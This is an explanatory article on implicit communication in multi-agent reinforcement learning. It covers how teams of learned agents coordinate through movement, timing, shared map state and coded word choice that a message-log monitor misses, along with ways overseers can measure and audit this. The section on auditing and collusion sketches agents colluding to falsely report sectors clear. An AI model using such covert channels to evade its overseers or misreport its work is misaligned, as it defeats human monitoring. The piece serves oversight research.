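# How learned agents coordinate outside their monitored messages

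## What a message monitor sees and what it misses

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, either programs or program-controlled robots, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Each agent follows a policy, a learned rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policies to collect more reward, a number that scores the outcome. Agents that all receive the same reward form a team, and teams learn ways to coordinate. Designers often give the team a message channel, a link meant for communication, which an overseer can log and read. But teams also coordinate through where the agents move, when they act and what they change around them, so an overseer who reads only the log gets an incomplete account.

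In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) analysed such teams with a standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent receives an observation that reveals part of the world's state, then picks an action. The agents' actions jointly determine how likely each next state is, and the whole team earns a single reward. If one agent's actions can alter what another agent observes, any action may double as a message.

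In an invented example, three drones, A, B and C, search a moor for a missing walker. Each has a camera that shows the ground beneath it and any other drone nearby. They share a radio link for short reports such as "sector clear" or "battery low", and an overseer at the base logs every report. The reward depends only on how soon the team finds the walker. Teams of this size do fly. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the Ukrainian firm Swarmer has fielded one scout and two bombers under a single operator. But the head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center told the news agency AFP, in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, that drone swarms were still in testing.

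### Four routes around the log

When agent A sends agent B a report, B's next observation contains both the report and A's position. Without the report, B would still observe A's position. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, use this difference to separate explicit from implicit communication. An older definition, from research on robots that work with people, calls communication implicit if nobody deliberately sent it. Grupen and colleagues point out that this would require ascribing human-like mental states to artificial agents, so they look at what each agent can do and observe instead. Wittner's (2026) survey, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, includes changes to the environment as well as actions. By these definitions, implicit communication means informing another agent through ordinary actions or their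 effects, without a designated message.

A message log can miss four routes:

- Movement: A banks east whenever its camera picks up something warm, and B, which can see A, shifts its own search eastward.
- Timing: A's "sector clear" comes late when the ground was hard to search, and B goes over late sectors a second time.
- Shared environment state: C marks squares as visited on a map that all three use for navigation, and B skips the marked squares.
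- The choice or wording of an innocent message: A can truthfully report "sector clear" or "nothing found", and B has learned that A tends to use the second phrase near the edge of its range.

A side channel is any route other than the message channel, so the first three routes are side channels. The log shows that a report was late only if it records times and somebody checks them. The fourth route uses the message channel itself, so the overseer has a record of all the words but doesn't know their second meaning.

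Computer security has long had names for two of the ways agents can communicate outside monitored messages. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a *covert timing channel* as a system feature that lets one entity signal to another by varying its use of a resource, which changes the response time that the other observes. It defines a *covert storage channel* as a feature that lets one entity write to a location that another later reads. Both definitions suit learned agents well because they describe a property of the system without referring to motive.

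What agents can communicate along these routes depends on what they already share. In an example from Goldman and Zilberstein, two robots have a plan: if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, they go to one meeting place, and otherwise to another. An onlooker who doesn't know the plan sees only that robot 2 is at A. The plan is a convention, a shared mapping from signals to meanings that works only among those who hold it. Engineers build such conventions on purpose. The Straits Times reports that Russian V2U attack drones have wings in different colours to show each drone's place in the order of attack, and that if the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target.

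Even logged messages can be poor evidence of what the agents are doing. In the simulations in Mordatch and Abbeel's *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), agents developed symbols for landmarks and actions, but when there was only one landmark they formed no symbol for it, because the context already supplied it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) warn in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that agents settle on a code that is sufficient for the task and may be opaque to people. They describe two networks that learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target, apparently by naming the object in it. The networks did nearly as well when tested on pictures of random noise, so their symbols cannot have been names for objects.

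### Cues, signals and hidden codes

Biologists have terms for behaviour that informs others. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, sorts cases by two tests adapted from the evolutionary theorist Scott-Phillips: whether the sender's behaviour evolved because of its effect on the receiver, and whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected by that behaviour. For learned agents, training or design takes the place of evolution.

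| | Sender's behaviour shaped by its effect? | Receiver's response shaped to fit? | Among the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A banks more sharply than its own search requires, and B follows |
| Cue | No | Yes | A slows down to examine a thicket, and B comes over |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A flies so close that its downwash pushes B aside |

Cues can turn into signals. A dog has to bare its teeth before it bites, so other dogs that noticed bared teeth could get away in time. According to Smit, selection then acted on both sides until teeth-baring became a threat display. He thinks a signal is unlikely to arise without such an earlier stage, because sender and receiver would have to change in matching ways at the same time. Learned policies could plausibly develop signals in a similar way, though the analogy is loose. A slows down for reasons unrelated to signalling, B's policy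 earns more reward by responding, and training can then favour a version of A that slows down more noticeably. Tracks from a single flight will rarely show how far this process has gone. To find out, one would compare A's behaviour with that of a drone trained where no teammate could see it.

Steganography hides information in a message or action that looks ordinary to everyone but the intended receiver. Implicit communication requires neither a disguise nor an observer to hide from. Anyone watching the moor can see A bank, and after enough flights could work out what the turn means. But an unfamiliar convention looks much like a secret one, and the log alone isn't enough to tell which it is. B's reading of "nothing found" could have developed by accident in training, without anyone benefiting from concealing it.

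### Why a team reward is enough

Mordatch and Abbeel show most plainly that agents can coordinate outside their messages without any pressure to hide. Their agents are particles on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. An agent may have a private goal that another agent must carry out, such as going to the red landmark, and all agents share the reward. In the main experiments the agents could not see one another and communicated with symbols. Mordatch and Abbeel then removed the symbols and let the agents see each other's position and gaze. The agent with the goal learned to look at the right landmark, and its partner went there. When gaze was hidden too, the first agent went to the landmark itself, although it received no explicit reward for doing so, and its partner followed. When the partner could see nothing at all, the first agent pushed it to the target, which is coercion in Smit's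 sense and conveys no information.

Training strengthens whatever actions raised the team's reward, whether they helped by moving the agent to a useful place or by informing a partner. Smit notes that signalling in nature is stable only if it benefits both sides. A shared reward guarantees that from the start. Concealing the signals would be an extra skill, which this reward does not reinforce.

Mordatch and Abbeel illustrate the three strategies with sample runs but don't report how often each appeared. Their agents also never had symbols and sight of one another at the same time, so the results don't show how much a team would communicate through movement if it also had a working message channel. Wittner gives a reason to expect less of it in that case. An action that has to both serve the task and inform a teammate may do neither as well as it could, and receivers must also learn to tell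 informative actions from routine ones. But a cue requires no extra action from the sender, since the drone had to fly somewhere anyway.

### Counting in bits

Comparing routes requires a unit. Entropy measures the uncertainty about an outcome. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has none.

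Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the walker is in the east or the west of the moor. A sees which, and turns. If A always turns the right way, its turn carries 1 bit about the walker's location. If it turns the right way nine times in ten, whichever side the walker is on, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the turn carries about 0.53. If A turns at random, it carries nothing. The same arithmetic works for messages, delays and positions, and Grupen and colleagues used a measure of this family to estimate that their simulated pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits per time step through position. The repertoire of actions sets a ceiling, since a drone choosing among four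 headings cannot convey more than 2 bits with one choice.

Mutual information doesn't distinguish communication from a shared response to the environment, which matters to anyone looking for hidden coordination. Goldman and Zilberstein separate direct and indirect communication from cases where agents observe a common feature of the world that none of them controls, such as the weather. If B and C both fly east in sunshine and west in rain, and sunshine and rain are equally likely, the mutual information between their headings is one bit, even though neither has told the other anything.

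### Positive signalling and positive listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of evidence for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or on what it does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would have on receiving a blank message. Both ideas extend from messages to actions.

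Suppose A transmits "turning east" before every eastward turn and "turning west" before every westward one. An analyst who compares the log with A's track finds a perfect match, and each message carries 1 bit of information about A's next turn if both directions are equally common. But B ignores these reports and flies a search pattern that the operator loaded before take-off, so its track would be the same if A's reports were random.

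Lowe and colleagues trained two agents to play simple games in which a table of payoffs, redrawn at random every round, set each agent's reward for every pair of actions. The agents exchanged messages before acting, with no penalty for sending them. In games where each agent had two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was clearly positive, at 0.202 on the paper's scale. When the researchers repeated the training with every message scrambled before delivery, so that no message could help anyone, the score was 0.198. In 89 per cent of test games of this size, altering the message made practically no difference to the other agent's choice. With eight actions each, the share was 99.9 per cent.

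The correlation arose because one neural network produced both the action and the message, so the features that determined the action also affected the message. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers lost little by ignoring the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table. Unlike the drones, these agents had partly conflicting interests. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that the failure is common, but they suspect that it can occur wherever actions and messages share a network, which is a common design.

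An agent's movements almost always carry some information about what it has seen, because its policy makes its actions depend on its observations. Since this positive signalling is nearly automatic, showing that agents really communicate through movement requires evidence of listening, meaning that other agents act differently in response to those movements.

Mutual information between one agent's messages and another's actions can fail to show that the second agent is listening. Suppose that B flies towards the side A reports when the air is calm and towards the opposite side in wind, and that calm and wind are equally frequent. B responds to every report, yet over many flights the mutual information between A's reports and B's headings is zero. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend holding the situation fixed, changing only the message, and checking whether the other agent's choice changes.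 Because the weather stays the same during this test, it can't be the cause of any change in B's heading.

### Auditing, jamming and collusion

Anyone who has to oversee or oppose such a team will want to know whether an overseer can audit the coordination, whether an outsider can jam it, and whether anyone can tell collusion from teamwork.

An audit of the drones would require the log, their tracks, the timing of their reports and the history of the shared map. It would also require a record of what each drone could observe, since B cannot respond to a turn it did not see. An overseer who has the policies can test directly for listening by rerunning them with one input changed. An outsider who has only the tracks must infer influence from correlations, which sunshine and rain could also explain.

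Jamming, which disrupts a communication link by interference, usually on radio frequencies, would block the drones' reports but leave their view of one another intact. Radio interference would not affect the V2U's coloured wings either, but The Straits Times notes that a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may skip ahead in the line and take its followers with it. A jamming trial is also weaker evidence about the messages than it seems, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Lowe and colleagues warn. A team may therefore fly badly with a jammed channel even if its messages never contained anything useful.

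Collusion is coordination by some agents toward a goal that conflicts with the task or rules they were given. If the operator changed the reward so that agents earned it for each sector reported clear, B and C might learn to leave the boggy ground to each other and both report it clear. They might use the same turns and delays that helped them search, and the mutual information between them could be the same as before. A private code between them would be another reason for suspicion, and researchers have begun to build tests for such codes among trading agents. But honest teams form conventions too, so the overseer would still have to compare what B and C did with what the operator had asked for, starting with whether either of them flew over the bog.

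## Simulated foragers that signal by timing and movement

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents could not choose between using symbols and watching one another. The simulated robots in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023) came closer to having that choice. They could vary the strength of a dedicated signal, but their movements also affected when a partner received it, and they evolved to communicate through their movements.

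Displaced communication is communication about something out of sight. The standard example is the honeybee's waggle dance, by which a returning forager indicates where it found flowers. To study how such communication could begin, Bernard and colleagues started with robots that had none and used artificial evolution. In this method, a program scores many randomly wired controllers on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats.

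### The ring

The robots moved along a circle, a quarter of which was the nest. Five foraging sites covered most of the rest, and only one held food in any trial. Each trial had one sender and one receiver, which started together in the middle of the nest and had 100 time steps. The sender could detect food when it stood on the right site, but the receiver could not. The sender emitted a signal with a strength between 0 and 1, which the receiver picked up only while both robots were in the nest.

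A pair's score depended on how long the receiver stood on the food during the last 20 steps of each trial. The food was at each site once over five trials. A perfect pair would score 1, and a receiver that always went to the same site would score 0.2. The sender earned nothing for reaching the food.

Each robot had a small neural network with five internal neurons that fed back into one another, which gave it a simple memory. The sender needed this memory because it signalled about a site it had already left. Each robot's genome was a list of numbers, 77 for a sender and 70 for a receiver, that set the connection strengths and a few other settings. Each population had 1,000 pairs. The paper's introduction describes reproduction as proportional to score, but its methods section specifies tournaments that copy the best of ten candidates. Each genome received an average of about half a mutation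 per generation. Evolution ran for 25,000 generations in 40 separate populations per treatment.

### Strength, onset and duration

The receiver could in principle learn the food's position from the signal's strength, onset, or duration. The onset and duration depended on the sender's movements, because no signal reached the receiver while the sender was away.

An idealised sender would set off at top speed, always in the same direction, and turn back as soon as it reached food. Moving an eighteenth of the circle per step, it would return to the nest after 6 steps if the food was at the first site, 14 if it was on the far side, and 24 if it was at the last site. A receiver waiting in the nest could identify the site from the delay alone, even if the signal always had the same strength.

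When Bernard and colleagues evolved pairs with the receiver's signal input fixed at zero, scores stayed near 0.2. Two thirds of those receivers went to the same site in every trial, and the rest drifted slowly through all five sites. With a working signal, the average score reached 0.472, even though the signal's strength differed between trials by only 0.005 on average. To check whether this small difference affected the score, they replaced the strength at each time step with its average over the five trials. The score barely changed, at 0.471.

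The researchers then interfered with the signal's timing in two ways. Shifting its onset significantly lowered the score in 38 of the 40 populations. Forcing the sender to stay in the nest once it had entered, which removed the information in the signal's duration, significantly lowered the score in 21. Twenty populations scored significantly lower under both changes, and one showed no significant drop under either.

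Each test altered one feature of the signal and then checked the receiver's behaviour, so the results are direct evidence of positive listening, of the kind Lowe and colleagues recommend. An overseer who logged only the signal's strength would have recorded an almost constant number. A log of when the receiver got the signal would have contained the information, because the timing still depended on the dedicated signal, which was the receiver's only way to tell whether the sender was home.

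### Blocking the timing

Bernard and colleagues then repeated the evolution with senders that always moved at one speed in one direction, so neither their arrival time nor the length of their stay could vary with the food's position. The pairs in all 40 populations now evolved to use the signal's strength. The average difference in strength between trials rose to 0.185, and these pairs did better than those that could use timing.

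| Treatment | Average score |
|---|---|
| No signal reaches the receiver | about 0.2 |
| Sender moves and signals freely | 0.472 |
| As above, with the strength averaged out after evolution | 0.471 |
| Sender keeps to one speed and direction | 0.510 |

The gain of about 8 per cent may not come entirely from the better carrier. A sender on a fixed circuit passes the sites without having to evolve a way to search them, which could have made its task easier. Neither group developed anything near a full code. A receiver that can distinguish only two signals can be right about at most two sites, for a score of 0.4. Both averages therefore correspond roughly to telling two or three sites apart.

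Communication by strength also took much longer to appear. Populations that could not use timing stayed at 0.2 for almost 800 generations on average, and individual populations took from 20 to 5,000 generations to rise above it. Populations that could use timing did so about 42 times sooner.

None of the free populations later switched to the better carrier, despite having 25,000 generations to do so. Bernard and colleagues think that switching would have lowered scores for a while, because a sender that abandons the old convention confuses a receiver that still follows it. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, found a similar lock-in among simulated robots that could flash a blue light while foraging near food and poison. When groups of identical robots competed against each other, 12 of 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach the light.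 The other eight lit up near the poison and mostly avoided the light. Populations with the food convention scored 0.43 and those with the poison convention 0.33, but none switched in the last 200 generations. Four populations switched in two other treatments, where robots that used the poison convention signalled far less reliably and so would have lost less by switching.

### How a cue becomes a signal

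Bernard and colleagues attribute the head start of timing to the sender's existing behaviour. A sender that finds food close to the nest tends to return early because it has a shorter distance to travel. At this stage its return is a cue. Receivers whose movements happen to depend on the delay find food more often, so their genomes spread. Selection then also favours senders whose return times separate the sites more clearly, because this helps their partners find food. Biologists call this process, in which a behaviour loses its original function and becomes a display, ritualisation.

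Signal strength had no comparable starting point, so sender and receiver had to change together. Smit describes the same obstacle for animal signals without an earlier cue. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020), in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, call this the main challenge in evolving communication, because selection can easily remove a signal or a response that appears without the other.

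To test the order of events, Bernard and colleagues identified the generation in which each population's senders first differed in onset time between food sites, and the generation in which its average score first rose significantly above 0.2. On average, the score rose 1.4 generations after the onset times diverged, and populations that were late with one tended to be late with the other (a correlation of 0.90). This fits the idea that receivers quickly exploited the onset times as a cue. But the gap had a standard deviation of 2.1 generations, more than its mean, so the order is less certain for any single population. The constrained treatment gives stronger support, because signal strength evolved slowly and communication took far longer to start when the experimenters removed the cue.

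The word "ritualisation" fits the experiment a little loosely. A bee flies out to collect food whether or not another bee watches it return, but the simulated senders scored only through their receivers, so their trips had no other use to lose when they became signals. Timing had an advantage because, on the ring, the length of a trip depended on where the food was.

### Competitors that dimmed their lights

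In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) used the same system to study what happens when informing others leaves a robot worse off. Their robots fed themselves, so any information they gave away about the food was a by-product of feeding.

Ten simulated robots shared an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained one point for each time step near the food and lost one for each step near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light visible to the others. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away. Each of the 20 runs had 100 such groups, or 1,000 robots. After every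 generation the 200 best robots became parents, and the program randomly assigned their offspring to new groups. Neighbours were therefore mostly unrelated, so a robot gained nothing by helping them.

In a control experiment, the robots' lights came on at random half the time. The lights still indicated where the food was, because the robots evolved to gather there. After generation 2, blue light was always more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to the light.

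In the main experiment the use of the light could evolve. To measure how much it revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light in each, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest, and so on. From the entropy H of these frequencies they calculated

I = (H_max − H) / H_max,

which is 0 if the light says nothing about the food's direction and 1 if it always settles it. The index climbed to 0.12 by generation 16, about a quarter of a bit out of a possible two. Then it fell steeply until about generation 46. After generation 52, the robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of them never did so near the food at all.

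However, the suppression was incomplete. About 11 per cent of the robots still had their lights on more than half the time near the food, and the population remained weakly attracted to blue. Mitri and colleagues argue that suppression weakens the selection that produces it. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by leaving its light on. Random mutations then keep some robots that do so in the population. The direct evidence for this is modest. Selection to dim the light was stronger when robots responded more to it, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

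A further test cut the mutation rate to a hundredth for the second half of the run. The robots then lit up near the food a third less, but their light carried no less information about where the food was. Fewer mutations also made the robots better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for the reduced flashing.

In Mitri's thesis, the effect of the lights on robots' scores depended on who shared the benefit. All four treatments used the same type of robot and light. Unrelated robots selected as individuals scored 4.7 per cent less with lights than without. In the other three treatments, where the robots were identical to one another, or selection acted on whole groups, or both, the lights raised scores by 7 to 17 per cent.

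### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using the rewards that policy earns, instead of breeding from the best of many, so there is no reason to expect the number of generations or the factor of 42 to apply to trained policies. Starting a code from nothing is difficult for them too.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a speaker that saw one handwritten digit and a listener that saw another. The speaker sent one of 20 messages, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. No pair learned to communicate usefully in 50 runs of ordinary training. The listener does best to ignore messages that are almost random, but the speaker then gets no feedback to learn from. When the researchers added a training bonus for varying the message with the digit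 the speaker saw, 49 of 50 runs succeeded.

On the ring, distance served the same purpose as that bonus, because it made the sender's return time vary with the food's position before any receiver responded. Policies trained by reward would therefore probably first exploit whatever already varies with a teammate's knowledge, as movement usually does. This is an inference, because the agents of Eccles and colleagues sent a symbol at every step, so the experiment did not test whether agents would use timing before content.

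Some forms of training would also make message content more likely to develop before timing. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, describe methods in which the sender's messages are continuous numbers and the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each message would have affected the receiver's results. This teaches the sender directly what to transmit, so it doesn't have to discover it by chance.

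A similar lock-in appeared in a second task, in which Eccles and colleagues trained one agent to find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels and another to collect it. Even with the added bonuses, a typical finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. Training did not replace this working code with a better one.

*From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) is the closest match to the blocking experiment. It trained simulated foragers to coordinate which item to pick up. Agents that could exchange messages but not see each other succeeded in 85 per cent of trials. Agents that could do neither succeeded in 40 per cent, which was below chance. Agents that could see each other but had no messages still picked up information from their partners' actions. These agents learned without messages from the start, just as each of Bernard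 and colleagues' constrained populations evolved under its constraint. Neither experiment shows that a team already relying on one carrier would switch to another if the first were blocked, and a team with fixed policies could not learn to switch.

Cazenille and colleagues warn that learning robots with diverging interests can develop poorer communication to gain an advantage over one another. Like Mitri's groups of identical robots, a team that runs copies of one policy for a shared reward has no such incentive. Agents with separate rewards might well learn to reveal less information. They might even suppress it more thoroughly than the evolved robots did, because a finished policy has no mutations to keep reintroducing behaviour that reveals it. But they would also gain less from each further reduction, as the evolved robots did. Some cues are hard to remove by any process. Mitri and colleagues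 give the example of a small rodent on the forest floor at night, which can keep to quieter ground but cannot move without making some noise.

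## Pursuit teams that coordinate by position

A pursuer in a simulated hunt cannot chase its prey without showing its teammates where it is, so these hunts are a natural place to look for implicit communication. A message log would be little help, since most of these teams have no message channel. Pursuers that close in from three sides may be responding to one another, or each may be responding only to the prey. Much of the research on such teams is about telling these two cases apart.

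### Catching a faster evader

Grupen and colleagues trained three pursuers to catch one evader on a flat surface whose opposite edges join, so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. On an endless plane, a faster evader could escape permanently. At each step, every pursuer saw the positions and headings of all four agents and chose its own next heading. Pursuers received 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 for every step without one. Each pursuer had its own neural network and learned separately from the others.

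The evader did not learn. It always took the heading θ that minimised

U(θ) = Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is highest when the evader heads straight for a pursuer, and dividing by the distance gives nearby pursuers more weight. The evader therefore runs for the widest gap. If pursuers stand equally far away to the east, north and west, it goes south.

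Slow pursuers cannot catch such an evader by running straight at it. Untrained ones move more or less at random, so they would almost never catch it and earn the reward they are supposed to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore made the task easy at first. The pursuers started out 1.2 times as fast as the evader and slowed in stages to 0.4 times its speed. Early in training, a scripted rule also drove each pursuer straight at the evader, and the networks learned from the resulting captures. Each pursuer thus learned to approach the evader before it had to learn to work with the others. Pursuers trained with only one of these aids, or with neither, never learned to catch the evader reliably.

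The researchers compared the main trained team with three others. "Greedy" pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored one another. "Pincer" pursuers followed a hand-written rule that exploited the evader's formula by having them form a circle and close off the gaps. The last team had the same training as the main team, but each pursuer could see only itself and the evader. All four teams usually caught an evader slower than themselves. The greedy team's success dropped off once the speeds were equal. The pincer team and the team whose members couldn't see one another failed at 0.8 times the evader's speed and below, while the main team still succeeded at half the evader's speed.

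The pursuers that could not see one another still learned to work as a team. Each always reached the evader from its own fixed angle. They had divided up the roles during training and needed no information from one another during the chase. Members of the main team also had preferred angles, but they used others when the chase required it.

The difference between these two teams is the best evidence in the paper that pursuers used one another's positions, because the teams were identical except in what they could see. Every member of the main team saw the evader, though, so a teammate's position revealed only where that teammate was and perhaps where it was going. That is enough to help close a gap, and it counts as implicit communication. But the position could have been just a cue, since the result does not require any pursuer to have moved differently for its teammates' benefit.

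Grupen and colleagues also make the weaker argument that if one team outperforms another, it must be better at coordination, communication or both. The pincer rule shows how much this argument depends on how the teams are labeled. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*. They described the rule as lacking this kind of communication, and concluded from the learned team's lead over it that success required a further exchange of information. In the 2022 paper they listed the rule as capable of implicit communication, and the capture rates were compatible with either description.

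### Bits exchanged through position

To measure how much the pursuers influenced one another, Grupen and colleagues calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's heading at one time step and another's heading at the next, averaged over all steps and pairs. A pursuer's heading determines where its teammates will next see it, so they interpreted the result as influence through position. The main team's average reached 0.375 bits per time step, while the other teams' averages never exceeded 0.15. The main team's average rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader. Its share of steps with above-average influence also rose, to nearly 30 per cent, while the other teams' shares stayed between 10 and 15 per cent.

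The paper concludes that the trained pursuers rely heavily on implicit signals. It uses a measure that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They also devised a more careful measure, which accounts for what the receiving agent sees.

### An agent that moves only when there is food

The more careful measure served as a reward. Jaques and colleagues gave some agents extra points for changing what others did. Suppose agent k has just chosen a move and agent j is about to choose. The program calculates how likely each of j's possible actions is, given k's actual move and everything j currently sees and remembers. It then repeats the calculation for other moves that k could have made, and averages the results. Agent k's bonus is the difference between the two, summed over all the agents it might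 influence:

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where sⱼ stands for what j sees and remembers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If j would have acted the same way whatever k did, the bonus is zero. On average, it equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions with j's situation held fixed.

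Five agents played games in which they earned a point for each apple they collected. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot harvest while cleaning. Jaques and colleagues examined a run in which one agent received the influence bonus. This agent moved only to go after an apple, while the others wandered as they waited for apples. When it moved towards an apple that a second agent could not see, the second agent's likely actions changed, because the movement meant that there was food in that direction. Another time, it turned away from the apple patch, and an agent at the river, which could not see the patch, could infer that nothing had grown. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for the presence or absence of apples, and observed a similar effect in a second game, Harvest.

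Unlike the pursuers' movements, these movements gave other agents information about something they could not see. They also qualify as a signal, because training rewarded the agent for its effect on observers. But the experiment does not show that such a signal would develop without that reward. The other agents also received the influencer's chosen move as an input, even when the influencer was out of sight. The description of the code comes from inspecting particular runs of high-scoring agents, with no count of how often the code appeared.

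Teams with the bonus had a final score of 190 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents, so the influence was probably useful. Letting agents see one another's moves without the bonus also helped, but less.

One agent can also influence another without giving it any information. In a test environment, one agent was trapped in a box that another could open. Agents trained with the influence bonus opened the box in 88 per cent of runs, and agents trained without it never did. The trapped agent behaved differently once the box was open because it now had somewhere to go, and this change earned the other agent a burst of bonus points. Even with a careful measure of influence, researchers therefore also need evidence of what the receiving agent learned.

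Jaques and colleagues used the simpler measure to analyse another experiment, in which the agents had a message channel. They found that influence was concentrated in a few moments, exceeding its average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. An average over a whole run can therefore miss real coordination. It can also indicate coordination where there was none, because the simpler measure ignores the situation both agents are responding to.

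### When both pursuers follow the prey

Suppose two pursuers, A and B, ignore each other, and each copies the prey's latest turn. The prey turns left or right with equal probability. Their moves always match and share 1 bit, although nothing passes between them, as with the drones that both steered by the weather. Here the common cause is the prey. To remove its effect, one calculates the mutual information with the prey's move P held fixed:

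I(A;B|P) = H(A|P) − H(A|B,P).

P determines A's move, whether or not B's move is also known, so both terms are zero and so is the result.

Comparing A's move with B's *next* move, as Grupen and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. If the prey repeats its previous turn nine times in ten, A's turn predicts B's next turn equally often, and the two share about 0.53 bits. If the prey repeated about 84 per cent of its turns, pursuers that had never seen each other would share 0.375 bits. This is not an estimate for Grupen and colleagues' game, where agents had many headings to choose from, but it shows that a score of that size could arise without communication.

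Their own data contain a smaller case of this. When the greedy pursuers moved at 0.4 times the evader's speed, their influence score rose slightly, although they ignored one another. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination" and trace it to moments such as a 60-step stretch when the three pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader. The pursuer on the left was almost equally far from the evader in both directions around the joined surface, so it kept switching between left and right while the evader zigzagged in the middle.

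The increase was small and probably does not account for most of the main team's 0.375 bits. But one cannot subtract the greedy team's score as a background level, because the evader moves differently when a better team hunts it. The calculation would have to be repeated with the evader's movement held fixed for each team.

Holding the prey's move fixed can also miss real dependence between pursuers. Suppose A copies the prey, and B, which cannot see the prey, copies A. B depends entirely on A, but because A's move always matches the prey's, the mutual information between A's and B's moves with the prey's move held fixed is again zero. If B reacts fast enough, the tracks look exactly as they did when the pursuers ignored each other. Making A turn the wrong way once would distinguish the two cases, since B would also turn the wrong way only if it was following A.

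The choice of what to hold fixed also matters. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) measures how far two agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other beyond what their current observations explain. This can reveal a convention by which agents head for different landmarks. But when pursuers can see one another, their observations include their teammates' positions, so the measure would exclude coordination through position. Grupen and colleagues' policies were also deterministic, so the same observation always led to the same heading. The measure would therefore be zero for these pursuers, however closely they followed their teammates. An analyst studying coordination through position should hold the prey's behaviour fixed but let the teammates' positions vary.

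Estimates of mutual information can also be too high. *Phase synchronization of fish schools through spatial gaps* (2026) compares the headings of two groups of fish. Even when an opaque barrier prevented the groups from responding to each other, a standard program estimated their mutual information at 0.46, give or take 0.07. Such programs overestimate when records are short and each moment resembles the one before, because a record then contains fewer independent observations than it seems to. The paper corrects for this by scrambling the time alignment of the two recordings while preserving the patterns within each. Grupen and colleagues included randomly moving pursuers for comparison, but random movement lacks the similarity between successive moments that causes this error.

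If the agents are still learning, even a scrambled comparison can report influence where there is none. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing one agent's past actions improves predictions of another's next action. They applied it to pairs of agents from separate training runs that had never met. In two games, the usual scrambled comparison reported influence in 100 and 99.95 per cent of these pairs. All the agents had gradually explored less during training, and this shared trend made their actions look connected. Scrambling only within short blocks of training time cut the false alarms to 5.25 and 5.50 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the test is meant to allow. In a version of one game with four learning agents, false alarms still reached 9.80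 per cent. Grupen and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring their teams after training, but anyone monitoring a team that keeps learning during use would face it.

### A hunter that moves like a pendulum

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tried to separate the predators from their prey by interfering with one of them. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) studied three predators chasing a prey with a 25 per cent higher top speed and 33 per cent greater acceleration. They compared a team that learned through MADDPG, an algorithm that uses information about all the agents to evaluate each one's actions during training, with two scripted teams. "Chasers" accelerated straight towards the prey. "Spring" predators did the same, but simulated springs connected them, so that each one's movement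 pulled on the others.

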